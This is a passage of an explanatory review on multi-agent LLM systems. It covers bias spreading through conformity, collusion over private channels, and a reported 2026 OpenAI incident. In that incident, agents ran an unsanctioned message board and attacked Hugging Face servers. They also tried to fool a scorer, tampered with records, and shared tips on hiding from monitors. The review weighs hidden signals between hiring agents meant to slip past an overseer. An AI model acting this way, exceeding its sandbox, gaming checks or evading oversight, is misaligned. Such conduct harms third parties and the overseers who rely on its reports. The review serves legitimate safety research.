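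Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three, adapted five from experiments on people and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. They kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 agents usually solved it when given all the facts and usually failed when each had only some of them. They then tested 15 models, with ten discussions per task. When the facts were split among agents, the agents chose correctly after discussion 30.1% of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% with split facts and 98.1% with all of them. GPT-5-Nano did no better after discussion than before it.

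The agents' main problem was that they didn't share all their facts. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues forced every agent to disclose everything in its first message, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. Telling agents to share everything was much less effective. On three tasks where GPT-4.1 scored 73.3% with all the facts, groups given this instruction reached only 46.7%. Weaker groups tended to agree on an option before members had shared their private facts. Discussion also helped less as groups grew, adding about 35 percentage points to accuracy with three agents and less than one point with seven.

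A newer model has the same problem. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench discussions with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with its reasoning mode off, in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. The majority vote was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 89.7% for the same model given every fact. Agents stated only 1.7% of private facts in full, though this partly reflects instructions that limited each message to one or two sentences and a count that missed paraphrases. The discussions were still not much use, since the model did better with no notes (35.9%) than with the full transcript (25.6%).

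HiddenBench's tasks are deliberately misleading, so its results exaggerate how often groups go wrong, but they do suggest how the hiring panel could fail without hidden signals. Suppose only the work-history agent knows that the other applicant has run a similar department for six years. The education agent speaks first and recommends the Northfield graduate. If the work-history agent agrees without mentioning the six years, the vote is unanimous and biased, even though that agent has learned nothing about the university. A reward for agreement would give it more reason to agree early.

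### How a slight preference becomes a consensus

Agents can also turn a weak shared bias into a strong collective one by copying each other. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) describes this with a model that physicists first used for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with its neighbours.

Suppose that a group chooses between two options over several rounds, and that each agent sees what the others chose in the previous round. Let $m_t$ be the average choice in round $t$, where −1 means that everyone chose the first option and +1 that everyone chose the second. Leaving out random fluctuations, the next round's average is

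$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\left(\frac{\lambda z\, m_t + b}{T}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is conformity, or how strongly each agent follows another's choice, and $z is the number of other agents it sees. $b$ is the agent's preference before any discussion, and $T$ is noise, the randomness in its choices. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and +1.

For small $x$, $\tanh(x)$ is almost equal to $x$, so without any initial preference each round multiplies a small imbalance by about $\lambda z/T$. The threshold is therefore at $\lambda z/T = 1$. Below it, the imbalance disappears, while above it, the imbalance grows until nearly every agent agrees, and even a slight initial preference is enough to determine which option wins.

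For example, agents with $b/T = 0.1$ would choose the second option 55% of the time on their own. In a large group, discussion raises this to about 60% when the ratio is 0.5 and about 95% when it is 1.5. The agents are equally biased in both cases, but those with the higher ratio are more inclined to follow each other.

In groups of ordinary size, the change is gradual instead of sudden. The equation also replaces individual partners with an average, which is a poor approximation for a panel of two. It can therefore indicate the direction of a change's effect on the hiring panel, but not its size.

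Okawa tested the predictions on 11 models. In one task, the agents chose between the letters O and I. In another, they assigned stereotyped sets of duties to a woman's or a man's name. Neither task had a right answer, so any consistent preference counted as a bias. Okawa varied the noise by changing the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, and could also make one option artificially more likely. At low temperatures, even weak biases led to near-unanimity within a few rounds. Higher temperatures mostly prevented this, as the equation predicts.

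However, temperature is a poor test of conformity because it also affects agents that never communicate. With $b = 0.1$ and no influence from others, lowering $T$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the chance of the preferred choice from 55% to 88%, so a group of such agents would agree much more often without copying anyone. Growth in agreement from round to round is better evidence, and Okawa found that too. At low temperatures, groups that picked investments or judged models' answers reached a biased consensus within one or two rounds of exchange. The investment groups favoured American shares, and the judges favoured answers from their own model.

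The account fits some models less well than others. When Okawa estimated conformity from the task about names, the GPT models had negative values, which would mean they tended to move away from the others' choices. Under the equation, conformity therefore cannot explain any consensus those models reached on that task.

The agents reached a biased consensus in the letter and name tasks even though they all saw the same question and exchanged only their choices. No agent had a private fact to pass on, and an answer of just "O" or "Jane" can carry little hidden meaning.

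### Conformity on résumé panels

Agents on hiring panels converge similarly. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), four agents scored résumés from 1 to 5 on their fit for a job. The agents had different specialities, such as experience or subject knowledge, and discussed each résumé over five rounds. In most settings, the variance of their scores fell by about half or more, and their average score had almost stopped changing by the last round.

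The researchers then instructed one agent to favour applicants according to ethnic and gender stereotypes, and withdrew the instruction after two rounds. They measured bias using 40 versions of each résumé that differed in the applicant's gender and ethnicity. The other agents picked up the bias, and it persisted after the instruction was gone. An employer who checked only the final round would find a biased panel in which no agent had biased instructions.

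Building the panel from different models did not solve this problem. Okawa, by contrast, found that mixing models weakened biased consensus. The final average choice ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of one model and from −0.5 to 0.2 in mixed groups. The two results are compatible because mixing can dilute a preference that only some models have, but it does less against a prejudice that many models share or a panel member that keeps arguing for it.

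How far a biased opinion spreads also depends on which agents see each other's answers. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, ran groups of five agents twice on the same cases, once normally and once with one or more agents' answers replaced by openly sexist ones. The agents predicted someone's income, chance of reoffending or readmission to hospital. With Qwen3-8B, the most susceptible model, replacing the first answer in a chain changed about 25% of the next agent's decisions. When all five agents could see each other's answers, replacing up to three answers changed little.

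Random replacement answers also changed many of Qwen3-8B's decisions, but only sexist replacements moved them consistently towards the stereotype. Other models reacted differently, and in chains Gemma-4-26B-A4B moved away from the sexist answer. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) reports that bias tended to grow along a chain, although an agent assigned to reflect reduced it before a summarising agent raised it again.

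A hiring panel in which the education agent gives an opinion and the work-history agent replies is more like the start of a chain than an open discussion among five agents. The work-history agent receives only one opinion about the university half of the file and has no third agent's opinion to compare it with.

Chataigner and colleagues also read the reasons that Qwen3-8B agents gave when they changed a correct decision to match the stereotype. The agents dismissed a woman's education or capital gains as insufficient, although the same facts had been enough before, and accepted weak evidence for men. Some explicitly rejected reasoning from gender and changed their decision anyway. The cause was a sexist remark that these agents had received openly, but someone who read only their replies might suspect a secret influence.

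### Most groups change little, a few get much worse

Discussion does not always increase bias. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) had groups of three different models predict whether a person earned over $50,000 or was a high credit risk. The agents talked for up to five rounds and stopped once all three agreed. Nearly every decision was unanimous, whether or not the group was biased.

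One of their measures of bias was the difference in accuracy between men and women. Three of the groups on the income task show how unpredictable the effect was (figures in percentage points):

| Models in the group | Gap for each model alone | Gap when agents build on each other's answers | Gap when agents draft alone first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 10.9, 10.8, 11.5 | 13.3 | 13.6 |
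| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 | 9.5, 10.8, 10.9 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.9, 15.8, 8.0 | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members and the second less biased than any of them.

Across all groups, this gap fell by a median of 3% on income and 8% on credit, relative to a member working alone. But at the 95th percentile it grew by 38% and 45%, and at the 99th it more than doubled. Among other measures, the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) typically grew a little and in the worst case was about ten times as large. The gap in how often the system recognised true positives fell by a median of 80%.

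The extreme cases deserve some suspicion. Madigan and colleagues report proportional changes, so a gap that grows from half a percentage point to five counts as a tenfold increase. The income task had 12 groups of three and two forms of discussion, giving at most 72 comparisons, so the 99th percentile depends almost entirely on the most extreme one. The test also covered only 488 people, and if a third were women, three more errors about women would widen the accuracy gap by nearly two points, about as much as the first group's increase. The study is good evidence that testing each model separately is not enough, but weaker evidence of how biased the worst groups are.

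### When biased agents reinforce each other

The hiring panel has two biased agents, and their combined effect could be larger than the sum of their separate ones. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for this in systems that predicted whether students would pass a course. They secretly instructed some agents to favour one sex in borderline cases, and measured the effect with what they call Favor Bias Strength:

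$$FBS = (b_f - r_f) + (r_d - b_d)$$

Here $b$ is the predicted failure rate without the instruction and $r$ is the rate with it, for the favoured group $f$ and the disfavoured group $d$. If predicted failures fall from 30% to 20% among women and rise from 30% to 35% among men, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A score of zero means the instruction had no net effect.

Susceptibility varied widely. GPT-5.4 stayed close to zero in most conditions, while Gemini 3 reached 0.497.

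One system combined three agents with a conventional statistical model. One agent summarised patterns in the data and another made a prediction. If that prediction agreed with the statistical model's, the system used the statistical model's result. Otherwise a judge agent decided. Gemini 3 filled all three roles, and the biased agents were instructed to favour women. Biasing one agent at a time gave scores of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008, which add up to 0.188. Biasing all three at once gave 0.366, nearly twice that sum.

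The system's design is enough to explain this apparent teamwork, even if neither agent has information about the other's bias. A biased predictor disagrees with the statistical model more often, which sends more cases to the judge. A biased judge then lets through predictions that a fair judge could correct.

The effect also varied with the model and the system. In the same test, the joint effect exceeded the sum only for Gemini 3 and, by a small margin, GPT-5.4. It fell short for the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models, although Wu and colleagues report similar patterns across models. In a simpler system without the statistical model or the judge, Gemini 3's joint effect of 0.497 was also well below the sum of 0.704.

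The statistical model was a useful safeguard as long as only the predictor was biased. It reduced the average effect of the instruction to favour women by 74% compared with the simpler system. However, that bias came from a prompt, and a bias learned from skewed data might behave differently. A statistical model trained on the employer's skewed records would also learn to favour Northfield, so it would not protect against that bias.

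### Copies that do better apart

Discussion can produce agreement at the expense of accuracy even without social prejudice. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave hard mathematics and science questions to teams of ten copies of a small model. In one condition, the copies read each other's answers and reasoning before revising their own. In another, each copy revised its answer alone. Teams in both conditions then voted.

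Discussion never produced a clear advantage over working alone. Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.7% on the science questions with discussion and 66.7% without it. With discussion, Ministral-3-8B fell from 48.3% to 20.7% on mathematics, below the score of a single copy answering once. For Llama-3.1-8B, the differences were too small to be significant. A single Qwen copy given ten times the usual space to check its own work also beat the discussing team on the science questions by 6 points.

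When copies of Qwen talked to each other, the average share giving the most common answer rose from 81.7% to 90.1%, but they were right less often. They adopted the majority's previous answer 85.5% of the time. On mathematics, seeing two other copies' answers produced nearly as much conformity as seeing nine.

The experiment used small models, and current ones may be harder to sway. All the copies also saw the same question, so discussion could not supply missing facts. On the hiring panel, discussion can supply them, because an agent working alone would never learn what was in the other half of the file. The experiment still gives a reason not to treat agreement between copies as confirmation.

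### When a vote follows something the agent never saw

Conformity and a hidden signal can both change the work-history agent's vote and make the panel unanimous for Northfield. They differ in whether that vote still depends on the university after controlling for the open arguments.

Suppose the panel judges 100 pairs, each with one Northfield graduate. In 60 pairs, the education agent openly recommends that graduate, and the work-history agent follows the recommendation 90% of the time. In the other 40, the education agent praises both applicants about equally. The work-history agent's half of the file favours neither side overall.

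| | Northfield votes after an open recommendation (60 pairs) | Northfield votes after equal praise (40 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persuasion only | 54 | 20 | 74 |
| Persuasion and a hidden signal | 54 | 36 | 90 |

Without a hidden signal, the work-history agent votes for Northfield 74 times out of 100, although it never sees a university. An investigator who expected 50 would wrongly suspect a hidden signal. The 40 pairs with equal praise are the informative ones, because the open argument in them gives the agent no reason to prefer Northfield.

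More generally, let $V$ be the work-history agent's vote, $U$ the university, $C$ the open content of the messages and $F$ the agent's own half of the file. If only ordinary persuasion is at work, then

$$P(V \mid U, C, F) = P(V \mid C, F)$$

If someone already knows the open arguments and the job records, also learning the university helps them predict the vote when there is a hidden signal, but not otherwise. We include $F$ because the job record may contain clues to the university.

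The hard part is deciding what belongs in $C$. A biased education agent may write more warmly or at greater length about Northfield graduates without using any code. That praise is unequal, and an investigator who classified it as equal would mistake plain enthusiasm for a hidden signal.

One way to check is to show the same messages and job records to a model that never learned from the skewed hiring data. If that model also favours Northfield, the messages are probably persuasive in themselves. This is not conclusive, because a copy of the same model might understand the hint even without that training. A model from another company is less likely to understand the hint, but it may also miss ordinary meanings.

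The votes are better evidence than the work-history agent's own explanation. In the experiment by Chataigner and colleagues, agents rejected gender as a reason while changing their decisions in line with it, so neither a denial that the university mattered nor a fluent argument about coursework would prove anything. If the 40 pairs with equal praise split evenly, the employer has a biased education agent and a compliant partner, but no sign of a secret channel between them.

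## Unsanctioned coordination in audits and in the 2026 OpenAI incident

Agents that could send a hidden signal might never do so, because it means coordinating against their employer's rules without being told to. Researchers have tested whether agents are willing to do this by giving them a private channel and recording how they use it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI set up their own message board and used it to try to cheat on a test.

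### A private line for two agents

Nakamura and colleagues ran their COLOSSEUM audit on three cooperative tasks: scheduling meetings, dividing up software jobs and transferring patients between hospitals. Each agent controls a few decisions, and a formula scores all the agents' decisions together. The agents exchange several rounds of messages and then act. Because the formula can score any set of decisions, the researchers can calculate how a different choice would have scored without running the agents again.

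The audit tests for collusion by adding a second channel that only two of the agents can read. These two keep their ordinary cooperative instructions, without being asked to favour each other. The audit then compares the results with those of the same team using only a public channel.

An agent's regret is the most it could have earned given what the others did, minus what it earned. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's own average regret. If the two partners each have a regret of 1 point and every other agent has a regret of 3, the pair's advantage is 2. The researchers also measure how far the whole team falls short of its best possible score, and they have GPT-5.4 rate the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

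They tested nineteen models in this way, then repeated the test with an instruction telling the pair to maximise its own joint reward:

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least 1 point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The count of 11 of 19 models is weak support for Nakamura and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend to collude unprompted. If the channel had no effect and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down by chance, at least 11 would go up about 32% of the time. At least 15 would go up only about 1% of the time, so the instruction clearly mattered. Some models may still have responded to the channel alone, since the count ignores how large each change was.

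The pair can also gain an advantage simply by having more chances to talk, whether or not anyone else can listen. In one message that the researchers print as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner that it will take a certain job because the job suits its skills, and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. This is ordinary teamwork, but two agents who settle their plans early may get the jobs that suit them best and leave the rest to the others. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. Giving the pair a second channel that everybody could read would help to separate the two.

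### Collusion on paper

Agents that plan to collude often fail to carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Even across models, collusion ratings of the conversations were a poor guide to the pair's advantage. The correlation was −0.14 with the instruction to favour the pair and −0.24 without it. Both could be due to chance, because with nineteen models a correlation has to reach about 0.46 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

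Some pairs lacked the power to carry out their plans. In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies usually got what they wanted, while pairs of ordinary departments often didn't. In the software task, when colluding agents claimed authority over their colleagues or traded favours with them, their own regret sometimes rose to more than two and a half times its usual level because both agents went after the same job.

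The two agents on the hiring panel cast all the votes, so they would have the power to carry out a plan to favour Northfield. They could still misunderstand each other, so a message that reads like such a plan would not show that the panel did favour Northfield. An auditor relying on messages could also miss real favouritism, since most of the models whose pairs gained an advantage from the private channel alone did not sound noticeably more collusive.

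### An unfair advantage on offer

The agents in that audit did not choose whether to have a private channel. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) made such a channel optional and described it as unfair.

The researchers used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down, say what they are, and risk elimination when they lose a challenge. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river. One agent is offered either a secret channel to another player or a secret strategic hint for them both. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it chooses a partner, who must also accept for the tool to work. There is no explicit penalty for refusing.

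Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, often while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused every time.

Agents that accepted did not always form an alliance. When offered the hint, GPT-4.1 chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance. One agent that reliably refuses can therefore block much of the collusion in a mixed group, at least when other agents keep choosing it.

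Zeng and Rudzicz then removed the instruction to maximise survival and points. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, but it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. The open-weight models' acceptance rates did not change.

The wording of the offer mattered even more for the two models that had refused. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rose from 0% to 58% for the channel and 90% for the hint. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the tools under neutral wording. Claude's original refusals may not have been about fairness, since it also refused two tools open to all players on equal terms, which Qwen2.5-72B accepted.

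An agent that accepts a neutrally described tool has not necessarily done anything wrong, because the tool is offered as part of the game and the agent may reasonably assume it is permitted. Accepting a tool after reading that it is unfair is more troubling, but the people running the game still offer it. The hiring panel, by contrast, has a clear rule against using the university, and no one offers the agents a way around it.

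To see what agents did with the tools, Zeng and Rudzicz had four small open-weight models play on after accepting. Partners coordinated against the other players, and a lasting gap in scores opened. In Liar's Bar, partners were partly obeying the hint's instruction not to challenge each other. The messages in the secret channel are better evidence, since the agents wrote them themselves. However, the researchers ran each condition with only three random seeds, and the four models are far behind current ones.

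### Does the channel invite the behaviour?

If an experimenter gives two agents a private channel, the agents will probably assume they are supposed to use it. A November 2026 experiment shows how much such cues matter. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five copies of one model to predict a set of hidden mathematical functions. Each agent could test only a few inputs per function and was scored only on its own predictions. The instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not tell the agents to use it.

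Several models used the board heavily. GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run and Gemini 4 Argon about 29, while GPT-6 Luna and three of the four Claude models posted none. Gemini 4 Argon benefited most, with its average score rising from 0.629 out of 1 without the board to 0.943 with it.

Eichhorn and colleagues next removed the board and any mention of other agents. In the workspace, they left a shared folder with a single note, supposedly from another agent, that asked for data. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra replied whenever they were short of data. Luna never replied, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the note. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

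So having a place to write was not enough to get agents talking, at least when they had no reason to think anyone would read their messages. When researchers tell agents about a private channel, as in COLOSSEUM, the agents have that reason. Such tests are poor evidence of whether agents would look for a channel on their own, but they can measure how agents use one they are given. This is worth knowing because many workplaces will give agents shared folders and message boards.

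Agents kept talking when they had useful information to share. At one budget, Sol agents posted about equally often before they first read a colleague's message, whether or not they were working on the same functions. After that, they posted about 32 more messages per run if all their functions were the same and about 8 more if none were. The education agent on the hiring panel also knows something its partner could use, so the panel resembles the case in which agents kept talking. But the Sol agents broke no rule by sharing and had no overseer.

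A shared board can even help enforce the rules. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes a coding task in which a mixed team had an optional board with no instructions about what the task allowed. A Claude Fable agent began telling the other agents to stay within the task's limits, and a Gemini agent checked the result.

### The message board at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. The fullest outside account of their behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

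OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an enclosed computing environment. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 went on to attack the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

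No researcher supplied this board or suggested that the agents talk. One agent concluded that it could not solve its task, noticed traces of other agents working in parallel, and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to each other.

### What the agents thought would earn a pass

In an ExploitGym task, an agent must break into a test program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to the instructions, any other approach will fail. The test's developers estimate that about 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw, so the task was impossible for many agents.

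The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They held back from submitting these flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI had no such check in place. The agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks, but they spent days trying to get past the scorer they expected.

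Like the education agent, these agents knew a fact that would earn the reward and expected a penalty if anyone saw them using it. They therefore looked for a way to make it appear that they had obtained the flag legitimately. They did not need to hint at the flag to one another, because they could discuss it openly on the board.

Each agent passed or failed independently, so the score gave them no direct reason to help each other. But a general way to satisfy the imagined scorer would have helped them all.

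### Why agents helped each other

The investigators had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face during its busiest hour of recruitment, and label their motives. An agent could have several:

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
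| Gaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the test program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

Most of these agents therefore had something to gain for their own tasks, or thought they did. About 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer. They often had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful.

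Self-interest does not explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing but give the others information. Many of these volunteers already believed the scorer would disqualify them. One still had a large budget left, and other agents urged it to give up its run for the team. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

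That reasoning works only if the agent cares about the others at least a little. Suppose it thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and that its sacrifice would let one more of its peers pass. If it values only its own score, the sacrifice loses it 0.05 expected passes and gains it nothing. If it values a peer's pass at a fraction $w$ of its own, it should make the sacrifice when $w$ is above 0.05. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would need a $w$ above 0.5. Because these agents believed their own tasks were hopeless, they had much less to lose by helping, but they also needed some reason to help.

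One agent was less generous. It had been the first to propose a certain kind of experiment, but it later cancelled its own version because it estimated that the experiment had perhaps a 20% risk of spoiling its task, for a benefit that would matter less than 5% of the time.

METR found very little explicit trading of favours and noticed no free-riding, and describes the agents as generally inclined to help their "peers". The source of this inclination is unclear. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain much of the behaviour, but the investigation did not cover training. The agents may also have treated messages from the board as instructions. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and another, asked to sacrifice its run, reasoned that it "should obey collective".

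This complicates the proposed control that rewards each hiring agent only for its own vote. The agents at OpenAI shared a great deal without any joint reward, and so did the agents predicting functions in the study by Eichhorn and colleagues. An education agent might reveal the university to the other agents out of a habit of being helpful, in which case the hints would continue after the employer removed the reward for agreement.

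### Copies that understood each other

Messages on the board were short and heavily abbreviated. Newcomers often seemed to understand them immediately, but the human investigators found many of them hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding material. METR suggests that the agents may have shared context, as copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks. This fits the idea that shared training makes messages clearer to a partner than to an outsider.

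The copies still had to develop conventions through use. One agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but no one wrote to it. About five hours later another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and the practice spread. Agents also confused one another's identities, and after one accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. This resembles the experiments with repeated signalling games, where copies that could not agree on a meaning in advance agreed on one after some practice.

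But the messages were in abbreviated English about the matter at hand. They were hard to read, like an engineer's notes, but an overseer who found the board could have seen fairly quickly that the agents were cheating. The messages were secret because of where they were posted, whereas a hidden signal would have to be sent where the overseer could see it.

### Deceiving the scorer and ignoring the humans

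At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% managed it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents always reasoned about fooling the automated scorer and often about getting past automated security checks. Reasoning about deceiving people was rare and mostly weak, though a few agents wrote bland, misleading descriptions of malicious changes to Hugging Face's software.

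The agents knew they were acting outside their task. One refused to join the attack because it considered it malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026), an analysis that draws on studies of how people behave in disasters, notes that OpenAI also reported some agents "walked away" from the group. Such objections seldom changed what happened, and over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined the attack. One explained why it carried on: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

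The investigators searched all the records and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. On a hiring panel, a work-history agent that recognised a forbidden hint might stay silent for equally ordinary reasons.

### How reliable are the findings about motives?

The size of the board and the content of its messages are fairly certain because they come from OpenAI's stored records, but claims about motives are less certain. The three investigators had six days on site and around 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident, to do most of the reading. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and the investigators warn that its summaries may have been too charitable. They did not have time to check the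 table of motives carefully. A model's written reasoning may also misstate why it acted, as in the experiment by Chataigner and colleagues.

OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where marked in the text. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who think these terms were too restrictive. One, policy researcher Peter Wildeford, said they made a truly independent investigation impossible. For the hiring panel, the most important omission is how the agents' behaviour arose in training, which would help show whether rewards had taught them to coordinate.

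### A second board, on a public wiki

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues reported another agent message board, on a little-used German programming wiki. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes the agents as working on some kind of web research test. *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents traded answers to a timed test and that volunteers soon found more such sites.

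Nolan reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits over about two months. OpenAI later confirmed the incident and called it a case of misalignment. Some edits gave tips on hiding from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent told the others how to continue. This is stronger evidence of concealment from people than the investigators found in the ExploitGym records, though here too the agents wrote on pages that anyone could read.

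The wiki also weakens the explanation that the ExploitGym board arose because the tasks were impossible. Trading answers would save agents time even on a test they could all pass.

### How close these cases come to the hiring panel

None of these cases combines a reward for unanimous votes with a bias from skewed training data:

| Case | Reward | Private information | Shared training | Concealment |
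|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring panel | Both agents must vote alike | One agent sees the university | Same skewed records | Message must get past an overseer |
| COLOSSEUM | Team's total score | Agents' own skills, costs and preferences | Mostly copies of one model | Researchers supply a private channel |
| Secret tools | Each player's own score | Players' cards in Liar's Bar | Both similar and different models | Researchers offer a secret tool |
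| Predicting functions | Each agent's own score | Each agent's test results | Copies of one model | None needed |
| ExploitGym board | Each agent's own pass | Findings about the test and scorer | Mostly copies of one internal model | Unsanctioned board, attempts to fool a scorer |
| German wiki | Probably each agent's own result | Answers to a timed test | Probably OpenAI models | Public pages, tips on avoiding monitors |

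The argument that agents will develop a hidden signal starts from the premise that their employer rewards them for agreeing. These cases cannot show how such a reward affects agents. COLOSSEUM comes closest, but its agents often did best by choosing different jobs.

They give more support to the premise that one agent may hold a fact its partner can use. Cards, test results and answers were all useful to a partner, and the agents predicting functions kept sharing for as long as their colleagues' results were relevant. In every case, though, the fact was useful because of the task itself. No agent wanted it because of a learned prejudice, so these cases don't support the part of the argument that relies on skewed records.

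Only the ExploitGym agents clearly changed their behaviour because they expected a penalty for openly using what they knew. This supports the idea that such a penalty can lead agents to hide a forbidden advantage instead of giving it up. It also supports the earlier objection that a pretext is the easier option, since the agents tried to produce a solution that looked legitimate.

None of these cases tested the premise that a partner can correctly read a message that an overseer misreads. COLOSSEUM and the secret-tool games gave the agents privacy, and the agents at OpenAI found places where nobody was watching.

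The OpenAI incidents are the best evidence for the last premise, that agents will coordinate against the rules. The agents did this without instructions, in some cases while recognising that it was wrong. The large number of agents may have made this more likely. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting such a board, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents would do so, and the others would only have to join in. In a panel of two, the chance would be 0.02%. An employer running 10,000 separate panels would also have 20,000 agents, but an idea that occurred to one panel could not spread to the others unless they shared a memory or workspace.

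If the agents had a shared workspace, they might not use hidden signals at all. The education agent could write "Northfield" in a shared file that the overseer never opens, and its messages to its partner would show no sign of coordination.

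## Changing the incentive and testing for hidden signals

An employer can't find every place where two agents might leave each other a note, so it makes sense to first address their reasons for doing so.

### Correcting the records

In the worked example, a hidden signal increases the agents' reward only because the employer scores the panel against past decisions that favoured Northfield. The employer therefore needs to correct both the records it uses to train the agents and those it uses to score them. If it corrects only the training data, the agents can learn the same bias again from their rewards.

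A common way to balance skewed data is to give extra weight to cases that break the pattern. The hiring-panel experiment had no such cases, because every candidate from one university, Northfield, received the same decision. Somebody would have to judge those files again without seeing the university, which would take 50 hours for 200 graduates at 15 minutes a file. Deleting the university from the records is quicker, but the agents may then learn to favour something correlated with it, such as experience at a local firm that recruits there.

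The case for this remedy rests mostly on arithmetic, since the experiment didn't test balanced records. Corrected records would remove the reward for using the university, but agents that already preferred it before fine-tuning might keep using it.

### Rewarding accuracy instead of unanimity

The employer can also stop rewarding unanimity and instead reward each agent for voting for the better applicant, using cases where someone has independently checked which applicant is better. The education agent then gains nothing by steering its partner, and it loses reward whenever it votes for a weaker Northfield graduate.

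Checking the agents' decisions is hard because employers see how the people they hired turned out, but not how the rejected applicants would have done. It is more practical to have experienced recruiters judge a random sample of complete files with the university hidden, and to train the agents on those judgments. If the recruiters have the same bias as the agents and can guess the university, rewarding the agents for matching them will bring the bias back.

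Individual rewards also give the agents less reason to help each other. An education agent that notices a missing qualification gains nothing by mentioning it. The employer could instead reward both agents when the panel's joint choice is right. They would then benefit from sharing relevant facts but not from signalling a candidate's university, because the university doesn't indicate who is better.

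The evidence for this remedy is indirect. In the mathematics experiments, training on correct answers improved accuracy far more than training on majority votes, but those models had no partner to hint to. Agents might also keep hinting out of habit after the incentive changes, as the OpenAI incident suggested.

### Separating the agents

If the agents never exchange messages, the education agent can't send a hidden signal or offer a pretext, but nobody combines the two halves of the file.

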